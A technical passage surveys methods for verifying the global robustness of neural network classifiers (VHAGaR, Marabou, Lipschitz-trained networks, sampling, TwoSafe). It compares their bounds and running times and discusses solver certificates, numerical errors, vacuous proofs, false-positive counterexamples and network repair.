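Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured how much each component contributes. Over six tests, full VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times as fast as the plain two-copy MILP. That average comes mostly from two tests, one with a 3 by 3 occlusion and one with a patch of up to 3 by 3 pixels, in which the plain MILP reached its three-hour limit and VHAGaR took less than a minute. In the other four, VHAGaR was between two and five times as fast. Removing only the attack made VHAGaR 1.7 times slower on average and left the final bounds the same, so most of the gain comes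 from the relations between the copies. None of the six tests used the l_∞ limit.

### Results under the l_∞ norm

The next table gives VHAGaR's l_∞ results for ε = 0.05 and 0.1, which are about 13 and 26 grey levels. Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. All bounds are percentages of the largest margin the network can produce, averaged over pairs of classes. Each pair had a time limit of three hours.

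| Network | Neurons | ε | VHAGaR's bounds | Time in minutes | Marabou's bounds | Highest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58 | 3.9 | 30–157 | 73 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81 | 0.4 | 54–154 | 73 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44 | 180 | 3–181 | 30 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59 | 166 | 17–202 | 30 |
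| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25–25 | 4.9 | 0–304 | 42 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.1 | 49–50 | 2.4 | 0–305 | 42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59 | 178 | 7–224 | 46 |

VHAGaR's bounds are far tighter than Marabou's. The average gap between the lower and upper bound over all perturbations was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. VHAGaR was also 130.6 times as fast. Marabou's average upper bound is above 100% in every row of the table. An upper bound above 100% proves nothing, because no image has a margin that high. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen cite the 2019 version of Marabou, so the comparison may not apply to version 2.0.

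Comparing the bounds with the last column shows whether the guarantees cover real images. At ε = 0.1, even VHAGaR's lower bound is above the highest margin in the dataset for all three MNIST networks, so on these averages the guarantee covers no image in the dataset. At ε = 0.05, the upper bound is below the highest margin for only two of the four networks. For the network with 2,077 neurons, the guarantee starts at a margin of 25%, and the most confident image has a margin of 42%. The paper doesn't report how many images lie between these values.

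The averages also make the guarantees look slightly better than they are, because each bound covers a change to only one particular class. To rule out every change of class, an image's margin has to exceed the highest of the nine bounds for its class. For example, with a 5 by 5 occlusion near the centre of the image, the MNIST network with 550 neurons cannot change its classification of a five to a four if the margin is above 2, but the margin must be above 13 to rule out a change to a zero.

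### Results for other perturbations

The other perturbations leave smaller gaps in most tests. The last column of the next table gives the highest margin at which the perturbation changed an image's class in a search of the dataset's 70,000 images.

| Network | Perturbation | VHAGaR's bounds | Time in minutes | Highest in the dataset search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Black 5 by 5 square in a corner | 9–9 | 0.8 | 0 |
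| MNIST, 550 neurons | Any change in a square of up to 9 by 9 near the centre | 36–36 | 0.5 | 13 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Brightening by up to 0.25 | 29–31 | 94 | 6 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Rotation by 10° | 80–81 | 1.6 | 11 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | 93–93 | 3.8 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Black 9 by 9 square in a corner | 24–25 | 7.4 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Any change in a square of up to 9 by 9 near the centre | 51–62 | 63 | 8 |

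Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the high bounds for small shifts and rotations counterintuitive. Even a rotation by 1° gives a bound of 71% to 74% on the smaller MNIST network. A likely reason is that VHAGaR considers every possible image, including images unlike any in the dataset. For example, if a checkerboard of single pixels shifts sideways by one pixel, nearly every pixel switches between black and white. That is the largest possible change under the l_∞ norm, although a person would hardly notice a one-pixel shift in a photograph.

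The last column fits this explanation. Rotation by 10° can change the class of an image with a margin of 80%, but no image in the dataset with a margin above 11% changed class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen treat the dataset figure as a loose lower bound on the true value. The dataset figure may be more relevant to a user who expects only realistic images, although it gives no guarantee about images outside the dataset.

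VHAGaR can also show where a network is vulnerable. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen divided the MNIST image into 4 by 4 squares and, for images classified as zero, computed a bound for arbitrary changes in each square. The network was most vulnerable near the centre, where the digit is. An attacker who accepts any wrong class can also succeed by changing a square in the background.

In 2025 Drachsler-Cohen returned to local robustness in a paper with Tzour-Shaday on checking many images together. Their only examples of global robustness verifiers are VHAGaR and the method of Leino and colleagues, which does not need a second copy of the network or a search.

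### Training the network to make the proof easy

A *Lipschitz constant* is an upper bound on how much a function's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. A single constant K for the difference between two logits applies to every pair of inputs in the domain, so the verifier doesn't have to track ReLU phases.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced these networks in 2021 as *GloRo Nets*, and Leino and Fredrikson explain how they compute K. The *spectral norm* of a layer's weight matrix is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector under the l_2 norm. A ReLU never increases a distance, so the product of all the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network.

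The network then gives the abstain class ⊥ a score of its own. If j is the class with the largest logit, the score is

y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + ε·K_ij over all classes i ≠ j

where K_ij is the constant for y_i − y_j. This is the highest score a rival could reach, relative to j, within distance ε. The network returns j if y_j is larger than y_⊥ and abstains otherwise. Training includes ⊥ as an extra class that is never the right answer, which encourages the network to keep its Lipschitz constants small and its margins large.

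Multiplying the norms assumes that each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most, which is usually too pessimistic. In the small network, the first layer has a spectral norm of 2. The difference y_A − y_B multiplies the hidden values by 4 and −4, which contributes a factor of 4√2, so the product is about 11.3. The true constant is only 4√2, about 5.7, because y_A − y_B = 4(x1 − x2). With the looser bound, the network would abstain unless the margin was twice as large as necessary. Leino and Fredrikson acknowledge that a loose bound makes the network abstain unnecessarily.

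Leino and Fredrikson estimate each spectral norm with the *power method*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early can give a value slightly too small for a strict proof. A certifier can avoid this by computing a guaranteed upper bound instead.

Researchers usually report results for these networks as *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and on which it is certified to be locally robust. In May 2025, Tobler and colleagues cited certified accuracies of 95.7% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.141. Their own formally verified certifier reached 83.65% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.25, with a network of 1,664 neurons.

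These distances are in the l_2 norm and are smaller than they look next to VHAGaR's. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the same amount, an l_2 distance of 0.141 allows a change of only 0.141/√3072, about 0.0025, which is less than one grey level. If only one colour value changes, it can change by up to 36 grey levels. For MNIST, an l_2 distance of 0.3 allows a uniform change of just under three grey levels, while VHAGaR's l_∞ limit of 0.05 allows almost 13. But the l_2 limit also allows a single pixel to change by 0.3, which the l_∞ limit doesn't, so neither guarantee implies the other.

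With this method, checking one answer takes little more time than running the network once. Leino and Fredrikson also trained such networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs that is harder than CIFAR-10 and has many more classes. They report certifying a safety property for aircraft collision avoidance in a single pass through one of their networks, while formal methods took hours on smaller networks. However, the designer has to train the network for this purpose. If a network was trained in the ordinary way, the product of the norms may be so large that the network would abstain on almost every image.

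### Sampling and what a probability leaves open

Sampling methods check a limited number of inputs and draw a statistical conclusion. They work on existing networks, and their running time depends mainly on how long each check takes. The conclusion depends on which inputs the method samples and what it computes from them.

For comparison with VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen adapted the gRoMA method. They drew 70,000 random images, found the margin up to which the perturbation could change each image's class, and averaged the results. For the MNIST network with 550 neurons at ε = 0.1, the average was 4.3% ± 0.6. Using VHAGaR, they showed that the class can change at margins up to at least 49%. These results are compatible because the margin for the worst image can be much larger than the average over random images.

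In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) aim to bound how common violations are. They sample inputs and check each one with a local robustness verifier. If at least a fraction p of all inputs are violations, the probability that n independent samples miss all of them is at most (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, 6,905 samples are enough to bring this probability below 0.001. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

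Blohm and colleagues use a stronger kind of sample called an *ε-net*, where ε is a probability, not a distance. For a chosen family of sets, an ε-net contains a point from every set whose probability is at least ε. One sample can therefore support conclusions about many sets at once, but it must be larger than a sample for a single set. They prove that the size of an ε-net doesn't depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the learning algorithm. They report that their method describes robustness better than earlier sampling methods and scales better than formal ones.

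At Marabou's average of 314 seconds each, 6,905 local checks would still take 25 days on one machine, so a user would need a faster local verifier. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution from which the samples are drawn. Almost no samples of random noise look like digits, and a result for ordinary photographs provides little information about the unusual images that an attacker might construct. An attacker can search for violations that random sampling would almost never find, so a low probability of violation offers less protection against attack than against random disturbances.

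### The largest networks so far

Some recent papers understate what exact methods have achieved. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* describes earlier formal methods, including VHAGaR, as limited to networks with hundreds of parameters. But VHAGaR's smallest MNIST network has 784 inputs and ten neurons in its first layer, so that layer alone has 7,840 weights. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues gave a limit of tens of neurons. That fits the earlier tool based on Marabou, but VHAGaR had handled 2,077 neurons two years before.

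The table lists the largest network for which each method produced a proof. It leaves out sampling, which produces none.

| Method | Network | Property | Norm and distance | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with two copies (2024) | Up to 50 neurons, tabular data | Asymmetric confidence | Separate limit per feature, 0.001 to 1 | Whole domain |
| TwoSafe, by Athavale and colleagues | 500 ReLUs, sensor data | Both confidence properties | l_∞, 0.01 | Whole domain |
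| VHAGaR, by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | 2,077 neurons, MNIST | Smallest safe margin | l_∞, 0.05 and 0.1 | All images |
| VHAGaR, by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | 664 neurons, CIFAR-10 | Smallest safe margin | Any change in a square of up to 9 by 9 pixels | All images |
| Twin-network algorithm (2022) | 5,824 neurons, MNIST | (ε, δ) output property | l_∞, 2/255 | All images |
| SABRE, by Fukuda and colleagues | 9,518 neurons, MNIST | (ε, δ) output property | l_∞, 1/256 to 3/256 | A small box around one image |
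| Lipschitz bound, by Tobler and colleagues | 1,664 neurons, Fashion-MNIST | Robust wherever the certifier accepts | l_2, 0.25 | All images |

SABRE's row is not comparable with the others because each of its proofs covers only close pairs of inputs near one image. The Lipschitz row uses a different norm and a network trained for certification, so it does not show how well the other methods would do on that network, or how well a Lipschitz bound would do on the networks in the other rows.

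VHAGaR and the twin-network algorithm come closest to being comparable, since both cover all MNIST images under the l_∞ norm. But VHAGaR's distance limits are 6 and 13 times as large, and it determines when the class can change, while the twin-network algorithm bounds the change in each logit. That bound implies a required margin of about 3 for the largest network, if the unreported outputs behave like the reported ones. The largest margin that network can produce is unknown, so 3 could be a high or a low percentage of it.

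The two confidence tools, TwoSafe and the 2024 tool based on Marabou, check the same asymmetric property, and VHAGaR checks a closely related one. Their rows still don't show which method is faster, because no published test runs TwoSafe and VHAGaR on the same network. Comparing neuron counts is a poor substitute for such a test, because at ε = 0.05 VHAGaR needed about five minutes per pair of classes for the MNIST network with 2,077 neurons but ran out of time on the one with 550.

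## Checking the solver's answer and saying what it means

For a two-copy query, the solver may return *sat*, return *unsat*, or fail to decide. A *sat* answer comes with two inputs, so anyone who has the network can check it in seconds by running the network on them. An *unsat* answer comes with no inputs to test, so the user has to rely on the solver, the encoding and the arithmetic. Even a correct answer may matter little in practice, for example if the network is rarely confident enough for the property to apply.

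### Sat: running the two inputs

The solver returns a value for every variable in the query, but its values for neurons and logits may be approximate. The user should therefore keep only the two inputs and run them through the real network, preferably in the software it will be deployed in. The pair must meet every condition of the query in this run: domain, distance, different classes and confidence. A pair that passes is a genuine violation, even if the solver made errors in finding it.

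If the confidence is too low, the encoding's approximation of softmax is the likely cause, as in the spurious counterexamples from the 2024 tool. If the two leading logits at x′ are equal, the pair is a tie. If the real logits clearly differ from the solver's, the likely cause is numerical tolerance.

Solvers compute with rounded numbers, so they accept solutions that violate constraints very slightly. By default, Gurobi accepts a phase variable within 0.00001 of a whole number. In the MILP encoding, the constraint h ≤ u·a keeps an inactive ReLU's output at zero only if a is exactly 0. With a = 0.00001 and a loose upper bound of u = 1,000, the output can be as large as 0.01. Later layers can amplify this error until the solver reports a change of class that the real network never makes. Tighter bounds on the neurons reduce this error.

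The solver can choose fractional grey levels, so image counterexamples need one more check. The user should round every pixel to the nearest level and run the two resulting images through the network again. If ε is a whole number of grey levels, rounding keeps the images within ε of each other in l_∞ distance. If ε = 0.05, which is 12.75 levels, the rounded images can be 13 levels apart, which exceeds ε.

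A spurious pair leaves the property undecided. The user can tighten the approximation and repeat the query, or start an ordinary adversarial attack from the pair, since a real violation may exist nearby.

### Unsat: certificates and machine-checked lemmas

Marabou can record a *proof certificate* for an *unsat* answer, which a separate and much simpler program can check. The small two-input network shows what a certificate contains. In its symmetric query for ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.55, the bounds fix every ReLU phase and leave four inequalities that conflict:

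x1 − x2 ≥ 0.05015

x2′ − x1′ ≥ 0.05015

x1′ − x1 ≥ −0.05

x2 − x2′ ≥ −0.05

Adding them cancels every variable and gives 0 ≥ 0.0003, which is false. In general, the checker multiplies each inequality by a non-negative number before adding, and the certificate is the list of these multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that multipliers giving a contradiction exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. If the solver had to split on ReLUs, the certificate is a tree with one list of multipliers for each final case. The checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

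A certificate shows only that the query has no solution, so it can be valid even when an encoding mistake makes the query describe the wrong network, domain or distance limit.

TwoSafe's soundness rests on lemmas about its zonotopes, which Athavale and colleagues checked in Isabelle, and on an argument about its queue. At every moment, each allowed pair is either in a zonotope still waiting in the queue or in one that TwoSafe has already proved safe, so when the queue is empty, every allowed pair is safe. These proofs apply to the algorithm with exact real numbers. The tool is a Julia program that calls Gurobi, and a programming or rounding error could still lead to a wrong answer.

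### The network that runs in use

A verifier usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two machines that add the same products in a different order can therefore return slightly different logits. Jia and Rinard (2020) discuss exploiting verified networks through these rounding errors.

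The query can allow for the difference between the deployed network's logits and their exact values. If every logit is within η of its exact value, a lead in the deployed network can exceed the exact lead by at most 2η, so the user lowers each required lead by 2η. In the asymmetric query, the condition on x′ becomes y′_j ≥ y′_i − 2η. If the relaxed query is *unsat*, the property also holds for the deployed network.

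For the small network, the symmetric proof at τ = 0.55 still holds if each logit is off by up to about 0.0003. Errors from ordinary 32-bit rounding are well below that, but storing logits between 0 and 4 in 256 steps can cause larger errors, because each step is about 0.016.

This issue matters in practice for LHC, the particle-classification network that TwoSafe verified. CERN runs it on reprogrammable chips, and such hardware often uses low-precision numbers. Athavale and colleagues mention QEBVerif, a tool that bounds the difference between a network and its low-precision version. Such a bound could supply η.

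### Wrong answers from verifiers

Two papers from 2026 report verifiers that called false properties true. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies local robustness when an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. In its tests auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds on network outputs, reported "Verified" for some images on which other tools had already found adversarial examples that changed no more pixels than allowed. The method is sound, but the code for this kind of attack assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1. Many networks take *standardised* inputs, which are computed by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With the values commonly used for MNIST, pixels then range from −0.42 to 2.82, so the code ignores most of the pixel values an attacker can choose.

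A user can make a similar mistake with ε. Under the same standardisation, a distance of 0.05 between pixel values becomes 0.162 between network inputs. Someone who leaves ε at 0.05 gets a proof that covers changes of up to about 4 grey levels instead of almost 13.

Such errors are hard to notice because most benchmarks have no known answers. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of the annual verification competition go by majority vote when verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerance. If no verifier finds a valid counterexample, they count the instance as robust, even if some verifiers ran out of time.

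Troxell and colleagues instead built networks whose robustness follows from their design and ran five verifiers on 225 local robustness problems. The table shows the number of correct answers within ten minutes for each of the six designs that Marabou supports.

| Why the class cannot change | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first layers map the whole ball to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 |
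| Each layer shrinks differences between inputs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The winning logit adds up differences that are never negative | 46 | 36 | 34 |
| The rival logits are convex, so they peak at corners of the box | 22 | 19 | 12 |
| ε is below the exact radius computed by a MILP solver | 31 | 19 | 19 |
| At least one ReLU in every pair is active | 14 | 13 | 2 |

The missing answers include timeouts, so Marabou, with 122 out of 168, was not necessarily wrong on all of the other 46. But several verifiers did return false *sat* answers, many because of numerical tolerance, for example when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. The labels for those problems also depend on a numerical solver, so they are less independent than the other labels. Running each reported counterexample through the network would show whether the *sat* answer was correct.

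Troxell and colleagues found the more dangerous error when they set ε above the exact radius, so that a counterexample had to exist. One popular verifier returned *unsat* because of a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". Its developers have since fixed the bug. A two-copy query contains such a condition if it allows any class other than i at x′. Using a separate query for each ordered pair of classes avoids the "or".

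Users can test their own two-copy setup in the same way. If a classifier returns two classes on a box-shaped domain, the plain property fails, so the query without a confidence condition must return *sat* for at least one pair of classes. To test a known *unsat* answer, users can use the third design in the table. Its winning logit is a positive constant plus an average of terms ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b larger than c, and all other logits are zero. Each term is at least zero for every s, so the network returns the same class for every input and is globally robust for every ε.

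### Timeouts and what they still allow

A timeout leaves the property undecided at that τ and ε, but results at other settings can narrow the undecided range. Raising τ or lowering ε only removes input pairs from those the property covers. A proof therefore still holds if τ is raised or ε is lowered, and a counterexample still holds if τ is lowered or ε is raised.

For HAR at ε = 0.01, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric property at a threshold of 0.6 and proved the property at 0.9, so the lowest threshold at which it holds must lie between these values. A user who needs a guarantee can use 0.9 without determining whether a lower threshold would also work.

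Binary search can find such a bound. The user tries the middle of the interval, moves down after a proof, and moves up after a counterexample or a timeout. Between 0.5 and 1, six queries are enough to find, to within 0.01, the lowest threshold the tool can prove, which takes at most 12 hours with a limit of two hours per query. The result is an upper bound on the true threshold, and it may be too high if the search moved up after a timeout. The same procedure over ε gives a distance that is certainly safe but perhaps smaller than necessary.

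Each counterexample can also narrow the interval. If its two inputs have confidences of 0.72 and 0.68, the symmetric property fails for every τ below 0.68 and the asymmetric one for every τ below 0.72, regardless of the threshold in the query.

On a box-shaped domain, the asymmetric property for ε implies the symmetric one for 2ε, so an existing proof sometimes covers a harder setting. For example, TwoSafe's asymmetric proof for HAR at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.99 also establishes the symmetric property at ε = 0.02, twice the largest distance that Athavale and colleagues tested on this network.

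If the interval remains too wide, it helps to know why the solver is slow. Two of the measures Troxell and colleagues propose are how much precision a simple range analysis loses and how many inputs the margin depends on. They calculate the second by dividing the square of the sum of the absolute slopes by the sum of the squared slopes. In the small network, the slopes are 4 and −4, which gives 64/32 = 2. On one image benchmark, seven problems had values above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers solved each one. Splitting inputs is unlikely to help in such cases. In another benchmark, the hardest 16 problems had extremely loose ranges, which suggests tightening the bounds first.

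### Proofs that cover almost nothing

A confidence property applies only to inputs that the network classifies with confidence above τ, so anyone who publishes a proof should also report the share of test inputs that meet this condition. The ACAS Xu proofs may be vacuous, because TwoSafe's checks found no input there with high enough confidence.

A query with one copy of the network can look for such an input. For the five classes of ACAS Xu at τ = 0.99, a lead of more than ln 396 (about 5.98) over every other class guarantees enough confidence, so the proof is not vacuous if the solver finds an input with that lead. A lead of ln 99 (about 4.60) is necessary, so the proof is vacuous if no class can reach it anywhere in the region. One confident input shows only that the proof is not vacuous, so the share of test inputs that are confident enough is more informative.

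A network that is confident everywhere can also pass because it hardly ever changes its answer. The 2024 results on tabular data may be an example, because a two-class network that passes at τ = 0.5 can change class only when a categorical value changes.

Comparing accuracy with the share of the largest class gives a rough check. The shares below are approximate and come from widely used versions of the datasets, which may differ from those Athavale and colleagues used in 2024.

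| Dataset | Reported accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Adult | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Law School | 0.94 | 0.95 |

None of the three networks is clearly better than always predicting the same class. The reported proofs for Adult and Law School reach down to about 0.5, so it is plausible that those networks always, or nearly always, return the same class. The German Credit network has similar accuracy but returns both classes, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a network is constant.

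The inference also depends on the threshold. The soundness theorem for the 2024 encoding covers two-class networks only for τ ≥ 0.51, and at τ = 0.51 the required lead is 0.04. With ε = 0.001, a network can change class and still pass if its logit difference changes by less than 40 per unit of distance, as it does in many ordinary networks. With ε = 1, the limit is 0.04 per unit, so the network has to be almost flat.

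Counting the predicted classes on the test set would help resolve the question. If two records with the same categorical values receive different classes, we can find a counterexample at τ = 0.5 without a solver by repeatedly halving the line between them.

### Counterexamples that are noise or ambiguous

A genuine violation may still not matter to the people who use the network. The solver can return any point in the domain, and most points in the space of images look like static. It may also return an image between two classes, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, for which either answer is reasonable.

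In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often the second case occurs in local checks. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks and called a counterexample a *false positive* if an expert would accept the network's class for it. In place of the expert, they used nine other classifiers on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, and they counted a label as acceptable if about 30% of those classifiers chose it. For one network from each dataset, they also checked the counterexamples by hand.

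| Share of false positives | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Other classifiers, all networks | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| Other classifiers, the network checked by hand | 6.9% | 1.95% |
| By hand, the same network | 11.4% | 5.7% |

Afzal and colleagues give 6.9% and 1.95% as their overall rates, but each figure matches only one network. The first row follows from their full counts. For MNIST, they state a rate of 12.86% by hand, but their counts give 11.4%, which agrees with their reported 88.63% of true positives.

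The classifiers are a poor substitute for human review. On the MNIST network checked by hand, they recognised only 35 of the 79 false positives and mislabelled 13 real errors as false positives.

Afzal and colleagues then had the verifier search only for classes that the other classifiers had not accepted for the original image. On the same MNIST network, the share of false positives fell to 3.2%, but the number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307. So for most images with an excusable counterexample, the verifier could find a less excusable one.

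These rates do not carry over to global checks. In a local check, both images stay close to a real photograph or digit. A global check has no such restriction, so noise is probably much more common among its counterexamples. Ambiguity is also a weaker excuse for a counterexample under a confidence property, because a network should give low confidence to an image that could equally well be a 4 or a 9. If it assigns two nearly identical images to different digits with 95% confidence, the network is at fault even if a person would hesitate over both.

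A designer who accepts confusion between two classes can leave out the queries for that pair. But the solver then will not check for any confusion between them, even cases where the network classifies a clear 4 as a 9 with high confidence.

Restricting the domain to realistic inputs is harder, because nobody has an exact definition of a realistic image. A second network could judge realism, but the proof would then depend on that network judging correctly. Attackers can also use unnatural images, and a faulty camera may produce them. Unnatural inputs cause no problem when the answer is *unsat*, because a proof for the whole box also covers the realistic inputs in it, however they are defined.

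The drawback is that a property counts as violated even if it fails only on impossible inputs. In HAR, for example, many of the 561 inputs are statistics of the same sensor signals, including their mean, maximum and minimum. The box lets these vary independently, so it includes many combinations that no real movement could produce. TwoSafe's counterexample at ε = 0.01 may be one of them. Adding known relations between inputs as linear constraints would exclude some impossible combinations without requiring a complete definition of realistic data.

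### Repairing a network that fails

If the counterexample matters, the designer can retrain the network or change its weights directly. REGLO, a method that Fu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, changes the weights directly. A network violates the (ε, δ) output property when an output changes by more than δ between two inputs at most ε apart, so its slope must exceed δ/ε somewhere on the line between them. A ReLU network has a constant slope within each of its linear pieces, so REGLO looks for the pieces that are too steep. It then solves a convex optimization problem to find the smallest weight change that provably repairs them.

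In the small network, setting ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3 limits the slope to 6. Where x1 is larger than x2, the logit y_A = 4(x1 − x2) changes by up to 8 per unit of l_∞ distance, so the property fails. Reducing the last layer's weights from 4 to 3 lowers the slope to 6, and the property holds. This would be a real improvement for a network that outputs an acceleration, but it achieves little for a classifier, because every input keeps its class.

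The same empty repair works on confidence properties. At ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.55, the small network fails the asymmetric property, but halving the last layer's weights to 2 makes it pass. The halving again changes no input's class, and the share of inputs above the threshold drops from 90% to 81%. After any repair, the designer therefore has to run the query again and compare the accuracy and the share of confident inputs with those of the original network.
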